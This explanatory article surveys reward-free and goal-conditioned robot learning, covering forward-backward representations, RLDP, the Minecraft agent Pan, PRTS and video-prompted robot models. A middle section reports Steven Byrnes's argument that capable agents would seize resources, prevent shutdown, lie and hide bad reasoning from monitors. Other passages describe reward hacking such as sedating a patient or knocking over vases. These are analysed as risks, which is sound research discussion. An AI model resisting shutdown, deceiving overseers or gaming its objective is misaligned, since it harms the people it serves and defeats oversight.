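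The expected times also depend on what the robot does next. The figures for cutting across assume that it spends a step in the puddle. A robot avoiding wet floors might enter by the same door and step round the puddle, spending 2.5 steps in the kitchen and none on the wet floor, which would beat going round. Current methods therefore train a policy that takes the weights as an input, usually written z and called the *task vector*. The agent practises on many random task vectors, and ψ(s, a, z) predicts what follows if it pursues z. At test time, the agent computes z from the scored states and runs the policy with that z.

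### What forward-backward representations add

With successor features, something still has to supply the features. *Forward-backward representations*, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021, learn them together with the predictions. Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, describe the method in terms of two networks. The forward network turns a state, an action and a task vector into a list of numbers F(s, a, z). The backward network turns any state g that the agent might visit into a list B(g) of the same length. Training aims for

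F(s, a, z) · B(g) ≈ M(s, a, g) / p(g),

where M is the expected discounted number of visits to g after the action, and p(g) is how common g is in the recordings.

The contrastive critic estimates nearly the same ratio, but its score is the logarithm. Logarithms are fine for comparing actions for one goal, but they can't be added up across many states. Ratios can. The value of an action is the sum of M(s, a, g) × r(g) over all states g, and substituting the formula above gives

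z = average of r(g) B(g) over the recordings

Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · z.

If only one state has a reward, z is a multiple of that state's backward list, and the task is ordinary goal-reaching. Any other reward is a weighted mixture of goals, and some of the weights can be negative. For example, suppose a robot is rewarded for being in the kitchen and penalized twice as much for being in the puddle. If kitchen and puddle states are equally common, z is proportional to B(kitchen) − 2B(puddle).

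Bagatella and colleagues restate a theorem from the original work that the agent is optimal for every bounded reward if the formula for M holds exactly for every z and the policy always takes the action with the highest F · z. The first condition is very hard to meet, because exact predictions generally need lists about as long as the number of possible state-action pairs. Practical lists are much shorter, so they can't capture some rewards. Training also relies on temporal-difference updates, so errors can build up over long tasks.

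### A simple method that keeps up

Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, asked whether learning good features has to be this complicated. Their method, RLDP, works as follows:

1. An encoder turns each state into a list of numbers.
2. A second network takes the current list and the next five recorded actions, and predicts the lists for the next five states.
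3. A penalty pushes the entries in the list to carry different information.
4. The encoder then stops changing, and its lists become the features for learning successor features and policies.

The penalty is necessary because the networks could otherwise predict perfectly by giving every state the same list. Jajoo and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when training without the penalty. The lists for different states became more alike, which reduces the range of rewards a weighted sum can express.

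They trained each method on reward-free data from an exploring agent, then tested it on four tasks for each of four simulated bodies. The table gives average returns, out of a maximum of 1,000 per task. PSM is another method that learns features by predicting where policies lead, and "random features" come from an untrained network.

| Body | Random features | Forward-backward | PSM | RLDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
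| Walker | 198 | 764 | 712 | 624 |
| Cheetah | 128 | 377 | 434 | 436 |
| Quadruped | 171 | 554 | 546 | 613 |
| Point mass | 183 | 610 | 629 | 671 |
| All 16 tasks | 170 | 576 | 580 | 586 |

The three learned methods are practically tied overall, since their scores on a single task often varied by more than 50 points between training runs. Individual tasks show larger gaps. Forward-backward scored 977 on the walker's flipping task and RLDP scored 493, while on the quadruped's jumping task RLDP scored 733 and forward-backward 567.

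These tests include running, which a goal state describes poorly. The agents can accept a reward for speed, but they don't yet run very well. The learned methods scored 334 to 451 on the walker's running task, compared with about 900 for standing. The two tasks have different reward scales, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much harder running is.

RLDP compared better with the other methods when the recordings covered only a narrow range of behaviour. It beat them on five of six such datasets, with ten training runs each. Jajoo and colleagues attribute this to its features, which it learns only from recorded actions. The other methods learn their features partly by estimating what would happen after actions that the recordings may not contain. On 45 tasks for a simulated humanoid, RLDP was competitive but not clearly ahead.

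Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) include another team's figures, which are less favourable to RLDP. On the same four kinds of body, RLDP averaged 610, forward-backward 648 and a newer method called TD-JEPA 661. The evidence supports the description of RLDP as a strong baseline in its paper's title, but doesn't show that it is the best method.

Yao and colleagues also use the predictions in a different way. Their critic learns which features follow a short series of actions if the agent then behaves as it did in the recordings. At test time, a separate policy that copies the recordings proposes actions, and the critic steers it towards proposals that suit the new reward. Alone, the copying policy averaged a return of 58 on the four bodies and a 3.0% success rate on OGBench tasks. With the critic's guidance, these rose to 655 and 38.6%, though the copying policy itself was unchanged.

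Part of the remaining problem is finding the right task vector, z. Asadulaev and colleagues point to evidence that the formula for z often yields a poor policy even when the agent has learned a better one. According to Jajoo and colleagues, a 2025 method improved performance by 10 to 40% by adjusting z after training. That method collects new experience in the environment, whereas Asadulaev and colleagues use the original recordings to estimate how well each candidate z would do, and penalise candidates that lead far from the recorded behaviour.

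### Finding out the reward by acting

All these tests assume that someone can score recorded states in advance. That isn't possible if the reward is, say, a user's reaction to what the robot has just done. Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, have the agent discover the reward by acting. After each step, it updates its estimate ẑ of the weights by regression. It then picks the task vector z with the highest value of

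ψ(s, z) · ẑ + bonus(ψ(s, z)).

The first term is the return the agent expects from pursuing z. The bonus is larger if pursuing z would take the agent to features it has rarely seen. The agent therefore explores with behaviours it already knows, and the bonus shrinks to zero as it learns the reward.

In a 9-by-9 grid with nine features and noisy rewards, the agent could follow the best policy after about 100 to 150 steps. Scoring all 81 squares beforehand would have taken fewer scores, so exploring is useful mainly when advance scoring is impossible. This small proof of concept started from features that could express the reward exactly, and Bagot and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails if the features don't capture the reward. When the features only marked which of nine blocks the agent was in, the agent also had no reason to explore the far corners of a block.

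### Rewards that do not fit

A weighted sum of features can't express every reward. Suppose the person wants the robot in the kitchen only where the floor is dry. They give 1 to dry spots in the kitchen and 0 to wet spots there and to all spots in the hallway. If wet and dry spots in both places are equally common among the scored states, regression gives weights of about (0.67, −0.33). Cutting across then has a value of 1.67, and going round has a value of 1.33. But the person has no preference between them, because the puddle is in the kitchen and both actions give the robot exactly two steps in the dry part. A third feature for "in the dry part of the kitchen" would fix this, but the agent needs it before training.

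Learned features make such gaps harder to notice, because nobody has a list of what they leave out. They are also limited by the recordings they are learned from. If nothing breaks in the recordings, the agent has no examples of a vase breaking or of the actions that cause it, so a large penalty for breakages may have little effect.

Rewards for states, like goals, can't account for past events that the state doesn't record, such as whether the vegetables were washed before cooking. Similarly, if the robot has no force sensor, no choice of reward weights will make it wash a patient gently.

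Other objectives can't be expressed as sums of rewards. Bagatella and colleagues describe a world with one state and two actions, where the aim is to use both actions equally often. If one action has a higher reward, the best policy always takes it. If the rewards are equal, every policy is optimal, including one that never tries the second action. So no choice of rewards guarantees that the agent will divide its time evenly. A robot has this kind of task when it must survey all the rooms in a building equally or patrol unpredictably.

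They solve this by training with a bonus for randomness, which produces policies that range from fully random to fully predictable. At test time, they search for the task vector whose policy's visits best match the objective. They prove that if the predictions are exact, a nearly optimal task vector exists for any smooth objective of this kind, but they don't prove that the search will find it.

### The means and the side effects

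A reward is therefore needed again, but only when the agent is used, which makes mistakes in it quicker to correct. With a pre-trained agent, participants in the study by Booth and colleagues could have changed a weight and seen the new behaviour almost at once, instead of training an agent on each new reward. But they could still have made the same mistakes, such as forgetting that the agent adds up its rewards.

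Goal states remove one family of errors. An agent that gets credit only at the goal can't earn more by pacing back and forth in front of it, but it is indifferent to everything the goal leaves out. Suppose a robot can fetch a cup in 10 steps by knocking over a vase, or in 12 steps by going around it. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 at the goal, the discounted returns are 0.904 and 0.886, so the robot knocks over the vase. It would knock over any number of vases to save a single step. If the vase falls at step 5, a penalty of 0.02 is enough to change the robot's choice. The size of the penalty is easy to choose here, but the designer first has to anticipate that the robot might knock over a vase.

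The humanoid that learned to vault a wall to reach its goal shows how much an agent's methods can differ from what people expect. Vaulting the wall was impressive in a simulator, but the wall could have been there to keep the robot out. A goal state alone includes no penalties for such behaviour. A written reward can include them, though the designer may leave one out, as in the lava example from inverse reward design.

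Recordings can supply some of the restraint that the goal state doesn't specify. If they show people carefully walking around vases, a policy that stays close to the recorded actions will usually do the same. This protection is weaker when the critic can push the policy far from the data, and absent when the recordings come from a script that moves things at random.

Someone must also choose the goal, and it can be wrong. A care robot whose goal is a patient lying quietly in bed at ten o'clock could achieve it by giving the patient a sedative. The criterion for reaching the goal matters too. Besides staying at the goal and arriving within a time limit, Modirshanechi and colleagues consider being at the goal at one exact moment, which would suit a robot that has to meet a train. Some reward-free methods teach an agent a varied set of skills before it has any goal. Modirshanechi and colleagues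 show that none of the training objectives they analyse for this is best for all three criteria, so designers need some idea beforehand of which criterion people will later use.

### The case for a field of reward design

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the trouble with rewards is instead a reason to put far more work into designing them, because the choice of reward function may decide whether a powerful agent cares about people at all.

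He starts by pointing out that much of what an agent learns depends on the reward, which takes little code to write. If someone swaps the rewards for winning and losing a board game, a program like AlphaZero becomes extremely good at losing. Yet he estimates that in a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning, a few paragraphs cover what the reward should be and the rest covers how to maximise it. He sees the same imbalance in neuroscience, where researchers interested in AI study how the brain learns from rewards but mostly ignore the innate drives that define those rewards.

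To show why the problem is hard, he compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. The two are the same in practice because only a detected lie can be penalised, even though the second penalty sounds much worse. An agent that maximises its reward could learn to lie well instead of to be honest.

Byrnes gives the fuller argument in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026). Reinforcement learning and planning algorithms search for whatever scores highest, including strategies the programmer never considered. In one case he cites, a student evolved a program to play a version of tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. The program won by default by requesting moves so far away that its opponent's program crashed. Byrnes expects much more capable agents to apply the same inventiveness to the real world. Gaining resources and preventing people from switching it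 off would help an agent achieve almost any objective. He therefore expects such agents to be "ruthless", meaning indifferent to whether people live or die, unless someone invents a reward function that prevents it.

His argument also covers goal-conditioned agents, since a goal is mathematically a kind of reward. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) gives the example of an objective that a person should be happy, which an agent could satisfy by drugging them. That objective could just as easily be a goal state. Replacing reward code with goals would therefore leave his problem unsolved, and it might make a solution harder to express if concern for people depends on more than the final outcome.

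Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists because humans are an example of one. On his account, the human brain also chooses actions by reinforcement learning and planning, but its innate rewards often lead to compassion and respect for norms. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he suggests that one of these innate drives, which he calls Approval Reward, plays a large part in human morality and self-image. He doesn't claim to have the answer, but he wants researchers to find out how these drives work and whether something similar could work in a machine.

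Experiments support the first part of his argument much better than the last. Simulated agents often ignore what their objective leaves out, as when the robots scored well while flailing or hopping backwards. But these agents had no knowledge of people and no way to deceive them, so the experiments can't show whether a more capable agent would turn against its users.

### Replies to Byrnes

One objection is that trained agents don't pursue reward. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* quotes a well-known version by TurnTrout, who argues that reward shapes an agent's habits of thought during training but does not become what the agent values. Byrnes accepts that agents won't maximise their reward function perfectly, but answers that an agent that wants a muddled mixture of other things is just as dangerous if concern for people isn't part of the mixture. This is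 a fair answer to anyone who expects imperfect training to produce kindness by luck, but it doesn't show that training can't produce concern for people in some other way.

Another objection is that the most capable systems people know, humans and language models, are mostly not ruthless. Byrnes attributes this in humans to their unusual innate rewards. He says language models mostly learn to imitate what people write, so they pick up human restraint along with human skills. Commenters on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* replied that developers now use more and more reinforcement learning on these models. One thought it more likely than not that a model's good character would survive if developers kept training it on character throughout. Byrnes expects that it would not survive if the model had to keep learning for a very long time without human input. Some test would then have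 to determine which new ideas to keep, and he thinks this test would gradually replace what the model learned from people.

Whether imitation protects against ruthlessness therefore depends on how much later training changes a model. The same question applies to a robot that learns from recordings of people and then from a critic. Developers could test it by measuring whether the robot keeps its careful habits as the critic gains influence.

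In a different reply, one commenter argues that compassion evolved without anyone designing it. People who seemed trustworthy found more allies, and the easiest way to seem trustworthy was to be trustworthy. The commenter suggests that developers could apply similar pressure to AI systems, and would have the advantage of seeing everything the system does and partly inspecting its internal workings. Byrnes responds that evolution selected the reward function over many generations, while developers normally write one and leave it fixed. Searching over reward functions this way would take far too many large training runs. He also expects a capable system to recognise when it is being watched, and fears that penalising bad thoughts would teach it to hide them.

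The argument about compute is weaker for small systems, since programs like Eureka already search over reward functions by training hundreds of agents. But those searches need a score for good behaviour, and whether an agent actually cares about people is much harder to score than whether it pressed the button.

Byrnes also considers two practical replies. The first is that laws and markets might make it profitable for AI systems to behave well. He agrees that they would at first, but worries that the systems could later do better by taking over. The second is that developers might correct bad behaviour as it appears, as they do with faulty rewards today. Byrnes says this works because current agents can't anticipate the correction and avoid it. Zero-shot methods make corrections faster, but a person must still notice the problem and the agent must still accept the new reward.

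## The comparison with language-model pre-training

Language models learned to write, translate and program largely by predicting text that nobody had labelled. The hope that robots could learn to act in a similar way, from recordings without rewards, rests on five premises:

1. Recorded behaviour is plentiful and includes the behaviour people want.
2. The recordings contain the actions, or a learner can infer them.
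3. One training objective keeps producing better agents as data and networks grow.
4. A person can ask the trained agent for a behaviour, much as they would prompt a language model.
5. The agent can do better than the behaviour in the recordings.

A weaker form of the argument still holds without the last premise, since a robot only as good at laundry as the people it learned from would be useful. The argument is much weaker if actions can't be recovered, because the robot might then recognise a folded shirt but be unable to fold one.

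### How much behaviour people have recorded

In *How to Train Your Robot*, Potter (2026) cites an estimate that all the good, accessible text in existence amounts to about 300 trillion tokens. GPT-3, an early large language model, trained on a thousandth of that. Each passage also provides many training examples, because the model can predict the next token at every point in it.

Nobody has a comparable stock of robot recordings. A common way to make them is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task with hand controls. This ties up both a person and a robot, and Potter understands that only a fraction of the recordings end up being useful for training. Skild AI's *Introducing S1*, which the robotics company published in August 2026, compares four sources of data:

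| Source | Closeness to the robot's own hardware | Variety | Ease of collecting more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | High | Low | Low |
| People using hand-held robot grippers | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Video from a person's own viewpoint | Low | High | High |
| Simulation | Moderate | Low | High |

Only the video is both varied and easy to collect, but it is the least like what a robot experiences. The largest dataset in Skild AI's controlled experiments contains 100,000 hours, which would take one person 50 years to record at 2,000 hours a year.

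More data is available for video games. Alex, a co-founder of Pantograph, says the company trained a model to play Minecraft on about 500,000 hours of video. At 20 frames a second, that is about 36 billion frames, though neighbouring frames are so similar that most add very little information.

Raw text also contains a lot of rubbish. Vedder notes in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that removing repeated passages, cookie notices and similar material shrank one collection of web pages from 6.1 terabytes to 750 gigabytes. Language-model developers could throw away almost nine-tenths of their data and still have plenty. Robotics companies have much less data to spare. Skild AI spends three dollars on quality control for every dollar it spends on collecting data.

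A large dataset can still leave out what a robot needs. Cooking videos, for example, mostly show skilled cooks, but a robot also has to learn how to recover from mistakes such as dropping an egg.

### A token is an action, a video frame is not

A language model trains by predicting the next token, which is the same kind of output it will have to produce later. The text itself records the writer's actions. A video of someone folding a shirt, by contrast, shows the cloth moving but not the forces the person's fingers apply, and a robot would need different forces anyway. Even in a game, the frames show a block breaking but not which key the player pressed or how far they moved the mouse.

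One solution is to infer the missing actions. For *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), OpenAI paid people to play Minecraft while software recorded their keys and mouse movements. A model trained on these recordings learned to infer each action from the frames before and after it. This model then labelled ordinary online videos with actions, and a second model learned to copy them. Inferring a past action is easier than choosing the next one because the video already shows the result.

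The method suits games because all players have much the same controls. OpenAI's model ran at 20 frames a second and used a mouse and keyboard, so its situation was close to that of the people in the videos. By contrast, a robot gripper does not share a set of controls with a human hand.

Pantograph's *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026) postpones the problem instead. It describes Pan, a model with 4 billion parameters that the company presented in July. The method works as follows:

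1. Take a frame from a video and treat a later frame as the goal, which is hindsight relabelling applied to video.
2. Train a model on what depends only on the frames. This includes a value function V(s, g), roughly the probability that the goal frame will come up in the player's future, and a prediction of the next frame for a player with that goal.
3. Use a smaller dataset that contains actions to turn the model into an agent.

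The value of a frame depends on who is playing, since an expert at the edge of a cliff is in less danger than a beginner. Pantograph suggests the model should infer the player's skill and habits from the rest of the video.

The smaller dataset may be enough because a good value function turns a long plan into a choice about the next step. In the simplest version, the agent picks the action with the highest

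Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′, g),

summed over the possible next states s′. Suppose a player stands in front of a gap. A jump reaches the far side with probability 0.7, where the value is 0.8, and otherwise the player falls to a place where the value is 0.1. Jumping is therefore worth 0.56 + 0.03 = 0.59. The first step of a detour leads to a value of 0.5, so the player should jump. The video alone can supply the three values, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5. The recorded actions only have to teach the agent what a jump does.

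This works only if the important difference between two actions is visible. In the earlier example of 100 attempts, one action reached the goal 20% of the time and the other 80%. If the actions are pressing a left or a right button and the video shows the hand, the model can learn a value of 0.2 for one frame and 0.8 for the other. If the buttons are out of view, the video shows only that 26 of 100 attempts succeeded, so the model cannot compare the two actions.

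Pan can fight monsters, look for particular objects, cross difficult obstacle courses and build structures. Its goal pictures show results such as a stone wall extended, a wooden floor added to a house, and a field harvested and replanted. The team did not train Pan specifically on any of these goals, and Alex says the team made the evaluation environments after training. He also says Pan is much less consistent than ordinary computer-controlled game characters, though it can do many more kinds of things.

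Pan is the closest of these systems to the original idea, since most of its training data has no rewards, task names or actions. So far, it works in only one game. A goal picture can also lead to a form of reward hacking. If the picture shows a finished wall, the agent might match it by walking to a similar wall nearby instead of building one.

### A goal-reaching objective in robot pre-training

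Robot models usually learn by copying recorded actions. *PRTS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps this objective and adds a contrastive one, in which the goal is a written instruction instead of a later state. The method starts with a model that already processes images and text, and trains it to produce robot commands as well.

The ordinary contrastive method draws a later state at random, with nearby states more likely. This doesn't work with an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink", which stays the same throughout the recording. Zhang and colleagues therefore give each step a weight that depends on how close it is to the end. For step t of a recording with T steps, its share of the total weight is

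q = γ^(T − t) / (the sum of these weights over all steps in the batch with the same instruction).

With γ = 0.99, a step 10 steps from the end has a weight of 0.90, and one 50 steps from the end has a weight of 0.61. If these are the only two steps in the batch with that instruction, their shares are 60% and 40%. Training pushes the model's probabilities towards these shares and towards zero for steps from other tasks. In the ideal case, the score for an action and an instruction becomes

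u(s, a) · v(instruction) = log Q + a constant for that instruction,

so comparing scores under one instruction is the same as comparing Q values.

A second contrastive objective works in the opposite direction and trains the model to identify which instruction belongs to a given state and action. Zhang and colleagues hide the instruction from the part of the model that represents the state and action, because otherwise the model could simply read the answer. Both objectives use the same pass through the network as the copying objective, so they add very little computation.

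The training data contained 167 billion tokens, a little over half as many as GPT-3's, although tokens for camera images and robot commands are not directly comparable with words. Training took a week on 64 high-end GPUs. Zhang and colleagues report the best results to date on four simulated benchmarks and a set of 14 real tasks. The gains were largest on long tasks, tasks with a lot of physical contact, and instructions the robot had not seen before.

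These results suggest that a goal-reaching objective can work at the scale of modern robot models. But PRTS needs actions and an instruction for each recording, so it cannot learn from unlabelled trajectories. It also assumes that an expert made each recording and that the recording ends in success. The weights depend only on time, so a pause counts as progress, as it does in the frame labels of Wu and colleagues.

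PRTS also doesn't use its critic to choose actions. In the last stage of training, the part of the model that controls the robot learns only by copying demonstrations. The goal-reaching objective may give that part better information, but it isn't trained to find a better way of doing the task than the one demonstrated.

### Recordings from people who wanted different things

A large collection of unlabelled behaviour comes from many people with different aims, and averaging over them can be misleading. Suppose a robot has to get to the kitchen, either along a corridor or by an unreliable lift. A quarter of the people who took the corridor went to the kitchen, and the rest chose to go to the bedroom. The lift took 40% of its passengers to the kitchen, wherever they wanted to go. A critic that averages over everyone therefore values the lift at 0.4 and the corridor at 0.25. But everyone who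 took the corridor to get to the kitchen succeeded, so the robot should take the corridor.

Zheng, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models*, try to infer the missing aims:

1. One network looks at the next recorded state and action, and turns them into a list of numbers z that represents the person's intention.
2. A second network learns to generate states that are likely to come up later, given the current state, the action and z. It learns by temporal differences, so it can join parts of different recordings.
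3. A penalty keeps z close to random noise unless it helps to predict the future.

The method assumes that a person's intention stays the same from one step to the next. A single step can also be ambiguous, since someone who picks up a cup may want to drink from it or wash it. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that pairs of steps don't always reveal what a person intended.

This first stage needs no rewards, but the second uses a separate dataset that has them. For each of many possible intentions, the agent generates N future states and estimates the value of an action as

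Q_z(s, a) = (1 / (1 − γ)) × (average reward of the N states).

If γ = 0.9 and 4 of 16 generated states have a reward of 1 while the others have 0, the estimate is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. The method combines these estimates with a rule that favours the more valuable intentions, then trains a policy to choose high-valued actions while staying close to the recorded ones.

Zheng and colleagues compared the method with eight others on 40 simulated tasks, four of which used camera images. It achieved 1.8 times the median return and a 36% higher success rate. All the methods performed about equally well on two of the easier simulated bodies, but on a robot arm with sparse rewards, the new method scored about 20 times as much as the others, which made hardly any progress. One of them did much better on the arm when rewards were dense, which suggests the new method helps most when rewards are rare.

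Two further tests support the claim that intentions matter. In the first, a version without them did significantly worse on both tasks where it was tested. In the second, an arm moved a block, and the intentions inferred for picking it up and putting it down formed clearly separate groups.

Inferring intentions from what happened next could also cause chance outcomes to be treated as intended. If the next state shows the lift going to the kitchen, z can encode that outcome, and the model would then predict that the lift always takes people with that "intention" to the kitchen. A robot that favours the most valuable intentions would choose the lift, even though passengers can't control where it goes. The penalty on z limits this problem but doesn't rule it out.

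The experiments also don't show what would happen at the scale of a language model. Each run took at most 12 hours on a single GPU.

### Asking for a behaviour

People prompt Pan with a picture because it can't process language yet. A picture has the same limits as any other goal state, and language has limits too. Paxton (2026) points out in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics* that "put away the groceries" doesn't specify where the milk goes or how the owner likes the jars arranged. He argues that people should instead prompt robots with a video of the task, which can show how to do it as well as the result.

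Skild AI tested this with S1, its general robot model. It trained some policies to follow written instructions and others to follow a video demonstration. Both groups used the same recordings, the same amount of computing and, apart from the prompt, the same network design. The table shows success rates on two kinds of task.

| Prompt | Familiar tasks, 1,000 hours of training data | New tasks, 100,000 hours of training data |
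|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 53% | 9% |
| Video demonstration | 43% | 66% |

The policy with written instructions needed further training on about 380 demonstrations of the new task to match the performance achieved with a single demonstration in the prompt. With 2,000 demonstrations, it reached 86%.

These percentages are averages over the steps of a task, and people stepped in after failures so that the later steps could still be scored. They are therefore a poor measure of how often the robot finishes a long task alone. If each of ten steps had a 66% chance of success, independently of the others, the robot would complete all ten less than 2% of the time. Real steps are not independent, so this is only a rough estimate.

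S1 doesn't always repeat the demonstration exactly. In one prompt, a person dropped an egg too early and made a mess, but the robot did the same step with a controlled movement. In another, the person used a watering can, and the robot used a cup of water because no watering can was available. These are individual examples, but they suggest the model can pick out what matters in a demonstration.

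Video may still leave out important information about the actions taken. In *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?* (2026), prompts also include the recorded actions, which helped with tasks that need fine control, such as following a drawing.

Paxton notes that language models learn to use examples in a prompt without special training, while robot models often have to be trained specifically to use a video as a prompt. S1 learns by watching a demonstration and predicting the actions in another recording of the same task, sometimes made in a different place or with a different body. Someone or something has to match those recordings, so they are not strictly unlabelled.

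### Imitation first, then rewards

The main rival view is that robot training should follow the whole history of language models, including the part that uses rewards. Vedder predicts that robots will learn first by imitation on a very large scale and then by reinforcement learning in simulation.

Vedder's argument begins with the weaknesses of imitation. A language model trained only to predict text learns to guess confidently when it lacks the answer, because a confident guess usually resembles the right text more than "I don't know" does. It also learns to treat its own earlier mistakes as evidence. Reinforcement learning reduces both problems by scoring the final answer, and Vedder says this stage now uses most of the computing for training language models.

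Robot models trained by imitation are also unreliable. People usually address this by taking over when the robot goes wrong and adding the correction to the training data. Vedder thinks doing this for every new task would take far too much work. He describes robotics as "science rich and data poor", and expects engineers to copy real situations into a simulator, train the robot there and then return it to the real world.

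Companies are already building tools for this. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system that turns one physical task into many simulated versions for training and testing. The AlphaNIST assembly policies show that an agent can learn a lot from a simple success test, given a good simulator.

Rewards also offer a clearer way to exceed human performance. Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026) says that models like S1 are "capped at human capability" because they learn from human data. The company had a simulated robot play soccer against recent versions of itself for 140 simulated years. The robot learned to dribble, shield the ball and tackle, and the learned behavior was then used on a real robot. Skild AI says the robot's only objective was to score, but Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) reports that it first went through drills based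 on human movements. It is also much easier to detect that a robot has scored than that a room is tidy.

Skills learned in simulation do not always transfer to the real world. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, describes a robot that learned to walk in simulation and then walked in the real world without any changes. The same strategy works less well for many other tasks, such as those involving soft cloth or wet soil, which are harder to simulate than a flat floor.

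A Minecraft experiment provides a different argument for the language-model route. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four language-model agents one instruction, to defeat the dragon at the end of the game. The agents wrote 2,783 programs to control their players and won after 27 hours and 14 minutes, without anyone assigning them roles or writing game-specific tools for them. Together they died 605 times, about once every 2.7 minutes.

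That task is much longer than building a wall. But the agents acted through a software library that turns short commands into movements, whereas Pan has to work from images and choose its own low-level actions. The result shows that a language model can plan a long task when something else handles the movements, but a household robot has no ready-made library for folding a shirt.

Vedder and Pantograph disagree most about when an agent should learn to pursue goals. Pantograph argues that leaving this to a later stage limits how well the behaviour generalises, while Vedder expects the later stage to provide the reliability that imitation lacks. A direct test would be to train two agents on the same recordings, one to copy the behaviour in them and the other to reach goals, and then give both the same practice with rewards. If the goal-reaching agent learned faster or handled more new tasks,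 the result would support Pantograph's argument.

### Language models that reward themselves

If language models need rewards after pre-training, the comparison gives little reason to think robots can do without them. Researchers have also tried to remove outside rewards from this later stage. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, studied methods that reward a model for being confident or for giving the same answer as most of its other attempts.

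Suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and training rewards the majority answer. If each round of training doubles the odds of A, its probability rises from 60% to 75%, 86% and then 92%. This helps if A is correct, but if B is correct, the model's accuracy on the question falls from 40% to 8%. The reward reinforces the answer the model already gave most often, without adding any information about which answer is correct.

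He and colleagues prove that such methods all sharpen the model's original preferences. In their experiments, performance rose and then fell with every method. The timing of this collapse depended mostly on how good the model's original preferences were, and adjusting the training settings did not prevent it. Training on small, specialised datasets avoided it, so the methods may still be useful for adapting a model to a narrow set of problems.

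Rewards that depend on something outside the model's own confidence looked more promising. One kind relies on checking solutions, which can be much easier than finding them. Another has the model reason before it predicts the next words of unlabelled text, and rewards it if the prediction is right. In early tests, a method based on checking continued to improve without the same collapse.

In goal-reaching, a relabelled goal records something that happened in the world, such as a cube reaching the shelf, so it gives the robot information that its own confidence can't. A robot that trains only on its own critic's scores lacks this information and may become more certain of the critic's mistakes.

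### What an agent would have to do

No single system meets all the conditions in the original argument. The evidence for each condition comes largely from different systems, some of which depend on labels or rewards.

| The agent would have to... | Evidence that it can | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Learn from recordings that include the wanted skills and recovery from mistakes | Pantograph trained Pan on a very large amount of Minecraft video | Robot recordings are scarce, and the most varied source shows human bodies |
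| Connect what it sees to its own controls using few recorded actions | Pan plays Minecraft after training on a smaller dataset with actions | A robot does not have the same body or controls as the people in a video |
| Keep improving with more data and larger networks, including on long tasks | S1 improved up to 100,000 hours, and a goal-reaching objective worked in PRTS at 4 billion parameters | S1 learns by predicting recorded actions; on stored data, goal-reaching methods gained little from depth and did not master eight cubes |
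| Do what a person asks, in the way they mean | S1 followed video prompts for new tasks with 66% success per step | The score allows human help, and training needs recordings matched by task |
| Do better than the recorded behaviour | Critics can join good parts of different recordings, and S1 corrected a clumsy demonstration | The clearest cases of superhuman performance come from rewards, as in chess and Go |
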